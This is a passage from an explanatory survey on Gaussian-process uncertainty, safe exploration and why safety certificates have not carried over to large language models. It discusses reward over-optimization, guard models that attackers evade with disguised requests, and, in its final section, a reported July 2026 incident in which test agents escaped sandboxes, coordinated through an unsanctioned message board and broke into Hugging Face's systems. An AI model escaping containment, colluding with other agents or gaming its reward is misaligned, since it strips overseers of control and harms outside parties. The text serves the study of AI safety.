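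With one adjustable weight, where λ = 1 and F = 99, the weight's standard deviation is 0.1. If an input's logit moves by 5 per unit change in the weight, the logit's standard deviation is 0.5. An input whose logit doesn't respond to the weight has a standard deviation of zero, however unfamiliar it is. The method treats the pretrained weights W₀ as certain, so it can fail to flag a question that fine-tuning didn't affect and that the pretrained model gets wrong.

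*BLoB* (2024) learns the means and variances of the correction together during fine-tuning, instead of adding the variances afterwards. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) starts from corrections that are already trained. According to this paper, BLoB's experiments showed that treating only the entries of A as random, and independent of each other, is enough to give useful estimates. With a rank of 8, each column of the 4,096-row correction can then vary in only 8 directions, and the method assumes there is no error in the others.

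### Rewards that the data do not support

Chatbot developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. If this goes on for too long, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, because the language model has found answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward over-optimization, and it is a distribution shift that the training process creates.

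GP-UCB adds uncertainty to a prediction to encourage exploration, but here it is useful to subtract it instead. Suppose answer A has an estimated reward of 0.6, give or take 0.05, and answer B has 0.8, give or take 0.5. GP-UCB would try B because its reward could be as high as 1.3. A cautious system would pick A because its reward is at least 0.55, while B's could be as low as 0.3. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyzes this principle, called pessimism, and proves that it gives a near-optimal policy when combined with a standard fit to the comparisons. The analysis assumes that the features describing an answer are fixed, but in practice training the reward model can change them.

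Pessimism requires an uncertainty for every answer. An ensemble of reward models can supply one, but all its members must stay in memory during training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the last layer of a single reward model instead. They write the reward as wᵀe, where e is the answer's hidden representation and w a list of learned weights, and define the uncertainty as

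U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),  with M = λI + Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum includes every answer in the comparison data, both preferred and rejected. The square root is the posterior standard deviation of a GP with the linear kernel eᵀe′/λ and a noise variance of 1, and b corresponds to β.

Suppose λ = 1 and the data consist of 100 answers with features (1, 0). Another answer with those features has an uncertainty of 0.10b, while one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b. Zhang and colleagues argue that this works because pretraining gives the model versatile features, while w depends entirely on the limited preference data. Wilson and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that a network's epistemic uncertainty comes from how it uses its features rather than from the features themselves.

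However, M overcounts the evidence from comparisons. In the standard model of preferences, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If both answers in each of 100 pairs have the value 1 on some feature, the feature cancels out, and the comparisons provide no information about its effect on reward. M still adds 200 for it. A new answer with the value 3 on that feature then gets an uncertainty of 0.21b, although it should still have its prior uncertainty of 3b.

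The method also can't detect a mistaken preference that is well represented in the data. If raters consistently favor confident answers over accurate ones, more comparisons reduce U without correcting the mistake.

### Testing the penalty

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether U tracks real errors in the reward. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on its preferences. They then trained a language model of the same size against the smaller reward model. The gap between the two rewards grew during training, and U generally grew with it. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, with roughly the same total size, tracked the gap less well on a summarization task, and using five models didn't fix this.

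Calculating U takes little compute. If e has 4,096 entries, the inverse of M has 16.8 million, about 0.2 percent of the parameter count of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the program calculates it only once.

Zhang and colleagues propose AdvPO, a milder penalty than subtracting U from each answer's reward. It finds the reward weights, within the range the data allow, that are worst for the language model's answers on average. The penalty is b √(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g is the average features of those answers minus the average features of a set of reference answers.

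The two methods differ when answers are unusual in opposite ways. Suppose two answers have features (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the reference answers' features average zero. Subtracting U penalizes both answers, but AdvPO's penalty is zero because any error in w that overrates one answer underrates the other by the same amount. This lets the language model improve more freely, but it protects only the average reward, so an individual answer's reward can still be far too high.

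For the final comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward models on real human preferences and judged the results with a mix of GPT-4 and human ratings. The table lists the percentages of wins and losses for the first method in each row. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue, wins / losses | Summaries, wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting U against no penalty | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
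| Subtracting U against an ensemble penalty | 39.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 26 |
| AdvPO against no penalty | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO against no penalty, both with reference answers | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |

Much of AdvPO's gain on summaries, where it reached 75 percent, comes from the reference answers. When both methods used them, AdvPO led 55 to 39. If each percentage point stands for one comparison, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. In dialogue, the reference answers made little difference to AdvPO's lead. Zhang and colleagues didn't test models of around 70 billion parameters, but say such experiments would be interesting.

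### Choosing which answers people should compare

Uncertainty in the reward can also guide data collection. Suppose a program draws many plausible reward functions. For one pair of answers, every function gives a 50 percent chance that people prefer the first answer. For another pair, half the functions give a 90 percent chance and half give 10 percent. The average is 50 percent for both pairs, but only a human comparison of the second pair would help decide between the functions.

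*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) applies this idea to preference queries. It draws on Thompson sampling, in which a program samples a function from its posterior and acts as if that function were true. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) also builds on Thompson sampling and describes two obstacles to using it. Sampling from the posterior is intractable for nearly all reward models of this size, and a posterior over rewards doesn't directly provide a model that can write answers.

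Choosing queries this way is exploration as in GP-UCB, without SafeOpt's restriction to safe trials. A poorly chosen query normally wastes a rater's time. It would be a safety problem only if showing or acting on the answer could do harm.

### Distances in guard models

Many deployed systems use a guard model, a separate classifier that blocks unsafe requests before they reach the language model. Guard models can fail on kinds of attack missing from their training data. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaptiveGuard* that LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guard model, blocked 72 percent of plainly worded unsafe requests but only 12 percent under the most effective of three attacks.

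Their own guard model, with 137 million parameters, also flags unfamiliar requests. It computes each request's Mahalanobis distance from the average safe request and the average unsafe one in its training data:

d = √((f − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − m))

where f is the request's hidden representation, m the class average and C the covariance of the training representations. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the request counts as unfamiliar. This is almost the same calculation as the uncertainty in the reward model, except that it measures features from a class average instead of from zero. The two methods have different origins, but both ask how far an input extends in directions where the training data vary little.

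The guard model flagged 95.5 percent of unfamiliar attacks, and 96.8 percent of the requests it flagged were attacks. After flagging a new kind of attack, the model typically needed two small updates to learn to block it, compared with four for LlamaGuard. However, Yang and colleagues had also trained the model to separate ordinary requests from a collection of attacks, so its training had already included examples of the general kind of input it was supposed to flag as unfamiliar.

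*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for harmful text that is built without harmful examples. It stores about 40,000 safe prompts, represents each with three pretrained text encoders, and flags text whose nearest neighbors look unusual. With the threshold set to catch 95 percent of harmful text, it wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of safe prompts on one benchmark of offensive language, compared with 75.2 percent for the best competing method. Running the check every 20 tokens while a language model was writing added less than 6 percent to the computing time.

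The safe prompts in these tests came from collections of instructions for assistants, while the harmful text came from each benchmark's own source, so a detector could score well by recognizing the source rather than the harm. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75 percent fewer wrongful refusals on the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, which is better evidence that the detector responds to more than style. But the premise that harmful requests are atypical does not always hold, since someone can ask for dangerous help in ordinary words.

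Even a false alarm rate of 2 percent is a burden when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, the detector catches 95 of them and raises 1,998 false alarms.

### Agreement among answers

A common way to check a language model for factual mistakes is to ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Self-consistency measures the share of answers that differ from the most common one. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. In *Distance Is All You Need*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) use a text encoder to convert each answer into a list of numbers, then add up the lists' distances from their average to get a score they call radial dispersion.

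They tested these methods on four language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using ten sampled answers per question. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones, averaged over the four models. GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and SVAMP contains simple arithmetic word problems. The first method uses only the probabilities the model gave to the words of a single answer.

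| Method | GPQA Diamond | SVAMP | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities, one answer | 0.641 | 0.663 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.506 | 0.823 | 0.697 |
| Self-consistency | 0.537 | 0.895 | 0.756 |
| Radial dispersion | 0.648 | 0.884 | 0.789 |
| Radial dispersion, weighted by probability | 0.660 | 0.895 | 0.797 |

On arithmetic, agreement among sampled answers was a good sign that an answer was right. On the hard science questions, semantic entropy and self-consistency were barely better than guessing. Even radial dispersion was hardly better than the word probabilities from a single answer, and it took about ten times as much computation. The science results are also noisier, because Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer.

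Disagreement measures how much a model's answers vary, which can differ from how accurate they are. When asked to name a French city, a model may give ten different correct answers. A model that learned a false date will repeat it ten times and appear certain. A GP's variance depends on where the training data lie, whereas disagreement scores are computed without using the training data.

### Why a ranking is not a certificate

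All these trials measured detection, ranking, calibration or the average quality of answers. None certified an action before a system took it. An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every uncertainty leaves it unchanged, but in safe exploration the same doubling can change whether an action is allowed.

The reward bound from Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a certificate. Their theorem states that, with probability 1 − δ, the true reward differs from the predicted one by at most U plus a constant. With a threshold h for acceptable answers, one could write a rule like the one SafeOpt uses without a Lipschitz constant:

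predicted reward − U − constant ≥ h

Nobody can apply this rule yet, because the theorem gives no value for the constant. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant when comparing answers, which doesn't change the ranking, but a certificate would be invalid without it. The theorem also assumes an infinitely wide network. Even a valid bound would cover only the reward, which reflects raters' preferences and may not indicate whether an answer is safe to act on.

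## Why the methods have not carried over to large models

Finding the missing constant in the reward bound wouldn't be enough to bring certified exploration to language models. So far, researchers have used safe exploration on drones, motors and simulated pendulums. On large models, they have used GP-style uncertainty mostly to rank inputs or answers by how doubtful they look. An explanation should account for both this difference in use and the small number of attempts. The oldest explanation is that the methods require too much computation.

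### The cost of a million points

An exact GP has to solve equations involving the matrix K, which takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations for n data points with the standard method. Fifty robot trials need about 42,000 operations, which any computer finishes instantly. A million points need 3.3 × 10¹⁷, or about nine hours on a processor that sustains 10 trillion operations a second. Memory is the tighter limit, because the matrix for a million points has a trillion entries and takes up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Fitting the lengthscale also means repeating the calculation for every value tried. *gp2Scale* (Noack, Risser and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely held belief that GPs suit only data sets of fewer than 10,000 points.

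Researchers have worked for decades to reduce this computation. *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025), a dissertation on the problem, reviews the main families of methods. Inducing-point methods replace the data with m representative points, which reduces the work to roughly nm² operations. With 1,024 representative points, a dataset of a million points needs about 10¹² operations, some 300,000 times fewer than the exact solution. Random features, which SNGP uses, turn the GP into a linear model with a fixed number of weights. Other methods exploit regular patterns in the matrix, or start from a rough solution of the equations and improve it step by step.

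In *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points*, Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019) used a solver that improves an approximate solution step by step. The solver only needs to multiply the matrix K by vectors, so the program can compute a block of rows, multiply it and discard it, without storing the whole matrix. On eight graphics processors (GPUs), they trained a GP on 1,311,539 household electricity records in 72 minutes. After another 3.4 hours of preparation, the model could make 1,000 predictions in under a second.

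GPs have since been run on much larger datasets. Noack and colleagues used kernels that give distant points a correlation of exactly zero, so most entries in the covariance matrix are zero. They ran a GP on 10 million temperature readings with 1,024 GPUs and estimate that a full run would take about a week. *Turbocharging Gaussian Process Inference with Approximate Sketch-and-Project* (Rathore, Frangella and colleagues, 2025) predicts the length of New York taxi rides from 331 million records, using a solver that updates a random block of about 165,000 records at a time. The solver matched the next-best method's final error in about 17 hours, which was 14 hours (45 percent) faster. *nuGPR* (Zhao and Sarin, 2025) reports up to 12 times lower peak memory use than the best existing GPU program.

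### Predictions are cheaper than error bars

These records are mostly about prediction, but a safety rule also needs the standard deviation, which is harder to compute at this scale. The posterior mean contains (K + τ²I)⁻¹y, which the program can compute once and reuse because the measurements y don't depend on the new input x. The variance contains (K + τ²I)⁻¹c(x), and c(x) changes with every new input, so each standard deviation needs its own solution or a shortcut.

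Rathore and colleagues used random posterior samples to judge uncertainty on smaller data sets. With 331 million records, they ran out of memory for these samples and reported only the prediction error. Noack and colleagues also reported only the prediction error for the 10 million temperatures, and it was 0.3 percent lower than that of the best approximation.

Wang and colleagues scored their exact GP's uncertainty as well as its predictions. The GP had the lowest prediction error on 10 of 12 data sets, but it had the best log-likelihood on only 5. Log-likelihood also penalizes error bars of the wrong size. On the electricity records, the GP's typical error was 0.055, compared with 0.084 for an inducing-point method, but its log-likelihood was worse. To keep the calculation stable, the researchers had set a minimum of 0.1 on the estimated noise. If that minimum applies to the variance, as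 seems likely from the scores, the GP's error bars were almost six times as wide as its typical error.

Exact GPs can have good error bars when the kernel suits the data. On 20,000 elevations across the United States, the exact GP by Noack and colleagues had an error of 136, compared with 150 for the best approximation. It also did better on a score that accounts for uncertainty (64 against 78, where lower is better).

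The amount of computation required used to be a good explanation, but it is now a weak one. It never applied to safe exploration, which rarely involves more than a few hundred trials. Detecting distribution shift in a large model can use features the model has already learned. A linear kernel on 4,096 features and a million examples takes about 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, which is less than two seconds on the processor that would need nine hours for the exact solution. Computation is still an obstacle to getting exact variances from a flexible kernel over many millions of examples. A certificate based on an approximate variance would need an extra margin for the approximation error.

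### A bump in a large box

The number of inputs is a bigger obstacle than the number of data points. A drone's controller had two gains to tune, while a language model's hidden representation often has thousands of entries.

Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved that no algorithm can avoid a cost that grows with dimension. They consider functions of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, with an RKHS norm of at most B. The algorithm must name an input whose value is, on average, within ε of the best. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν and noise of standard deviation τ, some function within the norm limit requires at least a constant times

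(τ²/ε²) · (B/ε)^(d/ν)

trials, whatever algorithm one uses.

The proof uses a nearly flat function on a box, with a single bump of height 2ε, and divides the box into cells about as wide as the bump. The bump could be in any cell, and only a point near its peak is good enough. A narrower bump has a larger norm, so the limit B on the norm determines how narrow the bump can be, and therefore how many cells there are. The number of cells grows as (B/ε)^(d/ν). Each cell needs on the order of τ²/ε² readings to distinguish a bump of this height from noise. Multiplying the number of cells by the readings per cell gives the bound.

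The table shows how much the bound grows when the permitted error is halved. For the squared-exponential kernel, which has a different formula, the permitted error is halved from 1 percent of B to 0.5 percent.

| Number of inputs | Matérn kernel, smoothness 5/2 | Squared-exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 times | 4.6 times |
| 10 | 64 times | 8 times |
| 20 | 1,024 times | 16 times |
| 100 | 4.4 trillion times | 4,400 times |

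The theorem doesn't give the number of trials a particular problem needs, because its constant can depend on the dimension and the lengthscale. The squared-exponential column looks much better only because that kernel rules out most narrow bumps by assumption.

Scarlett and colleagues studied optimization without safety limits, but their argument also applies to safety if the bump is turned into a dip. A narrow dip below the safety threshold could be in any cell, so a program can't certify the whole box as safe without checking every cell.

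A single trial certifies little of the input space when there are many inputs. In the one-observation example with β = 2, the reading of 1 at input 0 certified everything within 0.46 lengthscales. With a lengthscale of 0.5, this is a ball of radius 0.23. In a box with sides of length 1, the ball fills a sixth of the volume when there are two inputs, about a millionth when there are ten, and about 4 parts in 10¹⁵ when there are twenty.

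Upper bounds for safe exploration grow in a similar way. Wang and colleagues, who tuned the six gains of an electric motor, prove that a number of trials proportional to (β√d/ε)^d is enough to explore the reachable safe region. Halving ε multiplies this number by at least 64 for six gains and by at least a million for twenty. The theorem doesn't show that this many trials are necessary, so a better method might need far fewer.

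### Finding good settings without certifying them

For years, practical experience seemed to match the theory. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a widespread belief that GP optimization stops working at about 20 dimensions unless the user assumes more about the function.

Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, blame poor performance in high dimensions on the usual choice of lengthscale. The typical distance between two random points in a unit box grows with the square root of the number of inputs. With a fixed lengthscale of 0.5, the squared-exponential correlation at that distance is 0.51 for two inputs and 0.0003 for twenty-four, so with twenty-four inputs the GP treats almost every untested point as unrelated to the data. Hvarfner and colleagues let the lengthscale grow with the square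 root of the dimension too, which keeps the correlation at a typical distance constant. For example, if the lengthscale is 0.5 in six dimensions, the correlation is 0.14 there and remains 0.14 in a thousand dimensions.

With this change, ordinary GP optimization matched or beat specialized methods on most of the realistic tasks tested. It beat them by a wide margin on the largest task, which had 6,392 parameters for controlling a simulated humanoid. These results are consistent with the lower bound, because the bound concerns the worst function within the norm limit and these tasks are evidently much easier.

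Hvarfner and colleagues scored each method by the best value it found, and a bad trial only wasted time. Their assumption is also risky where safety matters. With 6,392 inputs, their scaling gives a starting lengthscale of about 16, while each input ranges only from 0 to 1. Moving one input across its whole range then leaves a correlation of 0.998 with the starting point, so the prior implies that no single parameter matters much. The program can shorten a lengthscale after data arrive, but a safety rule needs the right value before the first dangerous trial. With this prior, the rule would certify a change to one parameter even if that change disabled the brakes.

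Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) went further in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* and used a linear kernel. Linear models normally send the search to the edges of the search space, so they first mapped the inputs onto a sphere. Their method matched the best existing ones on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 dimensions.

A linear model has only about as many unknowns as the function has inputs, so a similar number of exact readings would determine it completely and shrink its error bars to zero everywhere, including in untested regions. The model is a useful simplification for an optimizer, because a wrong prediction only leads to another trial, but a safety rule that relied on those error bars could approve dangerous inputs. Doumont and colleagues say that true global optimization is nearly impossible when there are about as many trials as dimensions.

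Part of the gap between theory and practice is that the theory can require more exploration than a practical task does. *Regret Bounds for Gaussian-Process Optimization in Large Domains* (2021) points out that the early GP-UCB bounds are meaningful only if the user can run enough trials to reduce uncertainty over the whole function. Someone who just wants to improve on the current setting doesn't need to reduce uncertainty everywhere. A safe explorer doesn't need to certify the whole search space either, only a path from the starting point to a useful setting, as the SwissFEL trials did along one line at a time.

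High dimension therefore prevents broad certification when the only assumption is a generic kernel. Optimization is still possible, and a stronger assumption about the function could make certification feasible. But the certificate would depend on that assumption, and it is unclear what to assume for language models.

### What counts as near

An engineer has good reason to expect similar controller gains to produce similar flights on a drone, but similar texts can have very different effects. Two computer commands can differ by a single space, yet one deletes a temporary folder and the other deletes all of the user's files. A dangerous request in English also shares hardly any words with its Finnish translation. A kernel for safety would have to treat the two commands as far apart and the two requests as close together, and no agreed kernel does this for texts or plans.

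Simple distances work on some complex inputs. Noack and colleagues trained a GP on 60,000 handwritten digits to recognize fives, comparing images mainly by pixel differences. Its Brier score was 0.018, compared with about 0.08 for always predicting the overall frequency of fives. But the digit images are small, centered and plentiful. Noack and colleagues also warn that distances in high-dimensional spaces fall into a narrow range. With 1,000 inputs that each range from 0 to 1, two random points are about 12.9 apart, and about 95 percent of pairs are within 4 percent of that distance, which gives a kernel little basis for distinguishing near points from far ones.

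An alternative is to measure distance between a pretrained model's hidden representations. These reflect meaning much better than letters do, which is why the reward and guard models could use them. But a certificate also needs the true safety function to have a limited norm under the resulting kernel. Suppose the harmless command has a safety value of 1 and the destructive one −1, and the network places them 0.01 lengthscales apart. With the squared-exponential kernel, the norm, and therefore β, must be at least 200. If readings are accurate to 0.1, certifying even the harmless command would take more than 400 runs of it. If the network gives both commands the same representation, no function of that representation can give them different safety values, so no finite norm is large enough.

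### Letting the network learn the kernel

Deep kernel learning trains a network and a GP together, adjusting the network's weights to maximize the marginal likelihood, just as one would adjust a lengthscale. The kernel then depends on the data, so the standard safety theorem, which requires the kernel to be fixed before the noise occurs, no longer applies. Training the kernel this way can also make the error bars too small.

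Let R be the matrix of correlations between n measured points, ignoring noise, and v the prior variance. Hvarfner and colleagues give the value of v that fits best, yᵀR⁻¹y/n. Putting this into the log marginal likelihood leaves, apart from constants,

−½ n ln v − ½ ln det R

The determinant of R is small when the training points are strongly correlated, so a network can improve its score by making them look alike, as long as the GP still fits the measurements.

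Take two inputs that both gave a reading of 1, and let ρ be their correlation under the learned kernel. The best v is 1/(1 + ρ), and the score is

½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

For two training inputs with equal targets and no noise, the log marginal likelihood increases with the prior correlation ρ between their function values. The gain over ρ = 0 is 1.47 when ρ = 0.9 and 2.65 when ρ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The network therefore does best by giving the two inputs the same representation, and the fitted prior variance falls from 1 to 0.5 as it does so. With noise, the gain would be finite but would still increase with ρ.

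A single lengthscale leaves less room for this, because increasing it brings every pair of points closer, including pairs with very different readings. A network with millions of weights can merge some pairs and separate others. The result resembles feature collapse, except that here the GP's own training objective encourages it. Hvarfner and colleagues fixed v at 1 in their method so that it wouldn't shrink during a run, drawing on work by Ober and colleagues (2021) on the best-fitting v in models with more parameters than data.

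One remedy is to learn the kernel from separate data and then freeze it. Noise in later trials then can't influence the kernel, so that requirement of the theorem is met again. The limit on the norm is still missing, because the earlier data don't show how sharply safety changes between representations that are close together in the network.

The lack of a good measure of distance between inputs is the strongest explanation so far, and it accounts for much of the problem with dimension. A kernel that identified the few features on which risk depends would remove most of the other dimensions. The lack of such a kernel also fits the split between detectors and safety certificates. A detector can rank inputs fairly well with a kernel that is right most of the time, whereas a certificate can fail if the kernel wrongly treats one pair of inputs as alike.

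### What a drone has and an assistant lacks

Even with a perfect kernel, safe exploration with a large model would lack several things that are available when tuning a machine. Wang and colleagues began tuning their motor with a controller already known to be safe, measured safety after every test, and assumed that safety changed smoothly with the controller's gains.

Suppose a company wants to use the same approach for an AI assistant that can read and change files on its computers. Refusing every request is a safe starting point, but it reveals almost nothing about what happens when the assistant acts, so a GP couldn't certify any nearby behavior as safe. The company would do better to adjust a setting in small steps. For example, it could let the assistant take one action before a person reviews its work, then gradually raise that limit. With only a few such settings, dimension isn't a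 problem, and similar limits should usually have similar effects.

Safety is harder to measure in a large model than in a motor, where a sensor detects dangerous vibration within seconds. An AI assistant might leak data without anyone noticing for months, or do something that reviewers wrongly approve. The theorem behind the methods' safety guarantee assumes that measurement errors average to zero, so it does not cover errors that reviewers make consistently.

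Serious harm may also be too rare to measure. As with the hardware trials, a record without failures provides little information about rare ones. Even 10,000 actions without harm can't reliably distinguish a harm rate of one in 10,000 from a rate of two in 10,000.

The safety function may not be smooth even when the setting is a simple number. For example, raising the limit on an assistant's actions from five to six might give it just enough to copy a database and send it to an outsider. A safety function with such a sharp change has a steep slope and a large norm, so the method must use a wide margin everywhere. Other settings, such as whether the assistant has internet access, have no intermediate values to try.

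The function also has to stay the same between trials. If the company retrains the assistant, earlier results describe a different system. The time-varying version of safe optimization can handle gradual change by subtracting a margin that grows with the age of each reading. Suppose safety can drop by at most 0.05 per update, and a setting was measured at 0.6 above the threshold. After twelve updates, the margin reaches 0.6, and the reading can no longer show that the setting is above the threshold.

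Attackers are harder to handle than drift because they look for weak points and can find one overnight. LlamaGuard-8B, for example, missed most unsafe requests once attackers disguised them, although the model hadn't changed. A limit on how fast performance can change would have to allow for such a sudden drop in detection at any moment, so every certificate would expire immediately.

Researchers have, however, already relaxed most of these assumptions one at a time, to cover heavy-tailed noise, slow drift, unreliable actions and even arbitrary safety functions. Each extension requires a concession, such as wider margins or a permitted number of violations, and an AI assistant would need several extensions at once. The combined concessions might leave nothing to certify, but that is a guess until someone tries the combination on a real system.

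These missing ingredients explain well why large models lack certificates. They explain much less well why detection hasn't carried over, since it needs neither a safe starting point nor a safety reading after every action. A company could also still use safe optimization to adjust a few numerical limits around a large model, treating the model as part of the system being tuned.

### Does anyone want it?

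Perhaps developers have little use for these methods. Pretraining already gives large models fairly good calibration on many tasks, and developers who need better calibration can average several models. In the T5 trials, a model's success at detecting unfamiliar requests followed its general quality so closely that special uncertainty methods seemed to matter less. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore reasonably spend it on a better model.

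The common practice of scoring models by average accuracy adds to the problem. Suppose one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a new method cuts the error rate on those inputs from 50 percent to 10 percent. That improvement could matter a great deal to a hospital, but it would raise average accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points, too little to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

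GP papers also emphasize performance scores. For optimizers, the main result is the best value found, and for the largest runs it is the prediction error. These scores reward good predictions, which other models can also provide, and reveal little about the quality of the uncertainty estimates that safety researchers want.

Companies are willing to use GPs. Stenger and colleagues note that Vizier, Google's optimization service, uses Bayesian optimization and has tuned parameters for more than 70 million problems. Companies adopt a method on a huge scale when it saves time and requires no unusual guarantees from the user.

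Demand for safe exploration looks weak even where it would work. Robots and motors have a safe starting point, a handful of parameters and a sensor, yet only 16 of the 110 hardware papers used safe exploration. This suggests that weak demand limits adoption independently of the technical obstacles.

But published papers are poor evidence of what developers want. Developers would rarely use certificates for language models whether they didn't care about them or couldn't get them. Demand isn't the main obstacle, because even a developer willing to pay couldn't get a certified language model today. Certification requires a kernel that measures similarity in risk, a limit on the norm and a reliable safety reading, and money alone doesn't supply any of them. Weak demand better explains why developers neglect detection methods such as SNGP, which they could add to many models now at moderate cost.

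## What would be lost without such guarantees

Developers of large models already use other safeguards, so how much they lose without a GP certificate depends on how far those safeguards can replace it.

When its assumptions hold, a method like SafeOpt combines five properties. It checks whether each action is safe before the system takes it. With a stated probability, its confidence bound holds at all steps of a run simultaneously. Its uncertainty rises as inputs move away from the data, if the user has chosen a sensible kernel. Its theorem states its assumptions explicitly, so critics know what to challenge. The system also uses the standard deviation that limits exploration to choose where to measure next.

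The table compares this with five substitutes. In staged testing, a developer gives a system more access only after it has passed tests with less access. Containment means running a system in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, while people or programs monitor what it does.

| Method | Verdict before each action | Valid at every step at once | Uncertainty rises away from data | Written assumptions | Rule for which data to gather next |
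|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP method, assumptions met | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a suitable kernel | Yes | Yes |
| Ensembles | A score, no certificate | No | Often | No | Yes |
| Conformal methods | Yes | No, only on average | Only if the underlying model's does | Yes, a short list | No |
| Feature-distance detectors | A score, no certificate | No | Yes, unless the features collapse | Rarely | Partly |
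| Staged testing | Only before each stage | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Containment with monitoring | Containment only | No | No | Sometimes | No |

Ensembles come closest to doing everything a GP does. In ActSafe, for example, disagreement between networks both limited and directed exploration. But nobody can state the probability that an ensemble's bounds hold, and its members can all be confident about the same unfamiliar input. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, traces this overconfidence to standard training, which minimizes errors only on familiar data. Du proposes training models both to predict accurately on familiar inputs and to handle unfamiliar ones reliably. A GP with a suitable kernel doesn't need this extra training.

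Feature-distance detectors would still give higher uncertainty for inputs farther from the training data. They can also select inputs for people to label, although most have no rule for choosing the labels that would improve the model most.

Staged testing relies on extrapolation. A system that behaved well with access to ten files may also behave well with a thousand, but testers have no formula for how far a good result extends. A Gaussian process provides such a formula, although it may be wrong.

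Unlike the GP, containment doesn't have to predict what an agent will do, so it works on completely unfamiliar actions for as long as it holds.

### One violation in a hundred

If an agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, a conformal method that holds violations to 1 percent on average allows about 100 violations. A bound that holds for the whole run with 99 percent probability allows none in 99 runs out of 100.

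The bound doesn't cover the hundredth run, where all 10,000 actions could be violations, an average of 100 per run over all hundred runs. So the two guarantees allow the same total number of violations at worst, but differ in how those violations are spread across runs. For mild side effects or misfiled documents, the spread hardly matters.

Losing such guarantees matters a great deal if one violation can destroy the drone or leak the database. If each action has an independent 1 percent chance of being a violation, the chance of 10,000 clean actions in a row is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. To have a 99 percent chance of 10,000 clean actions, the violation rate has to be about one in a million per action. Showing such a low rate by testing alone would take about 3 million clean actions, even if they were all independent and equally risky.

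Someone using a conformal method could set the limit lower, since Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee for any limit above zero. But a limit below 1 in 10,000 does not allow even one violation in a run of this length. With no assumption about the safety function, any untried action might be unsafe, so the only sure way to stay within that limit is to repeat actions already known to be safe. Guaranteeing no violations while an agent tries new actions therefore requires some assumption about those actions.

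Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method that estimates the assumptions from data on similar problems. It could help a company with many similar systems, but it has no formal guarantee.

### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, using sandboxes that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out, and from July 11 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The OpenAI alert that led to the discovery came eight days later, on July 19.

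For METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behavior during six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board from their separate sandboxes. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. Their findings therefore don't cover the preceding weeks, when OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

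A safe-exploration theorem requires a safety threshold, a safe starting point, prompt measurements of safety, a safety function that doesn't change over time, and a kernel under which that function's norm is bounded. OpenAI met some of these conditions.

The threshold was clear, because the agents weren't supposed to reach the internet. There was also a safe action of a kind, since an agent that stops and reports failure harms nobody. But OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI describes this as a problem of difficult tasks "without a safe exit." SafeMDP, the rover algorithm, enters a state only if it has found a safe way back, but the evaluation had no equivalent check.

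Safety information didn't reach the people who needed it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found other cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage, and a security team closed some of the routes the agents had used. The leaders of that response didn't know the significance of the message board, and the evaluations resumed. SafeOpt, by contrast, adds every measurement to its Gaussian-process model before the next trial.

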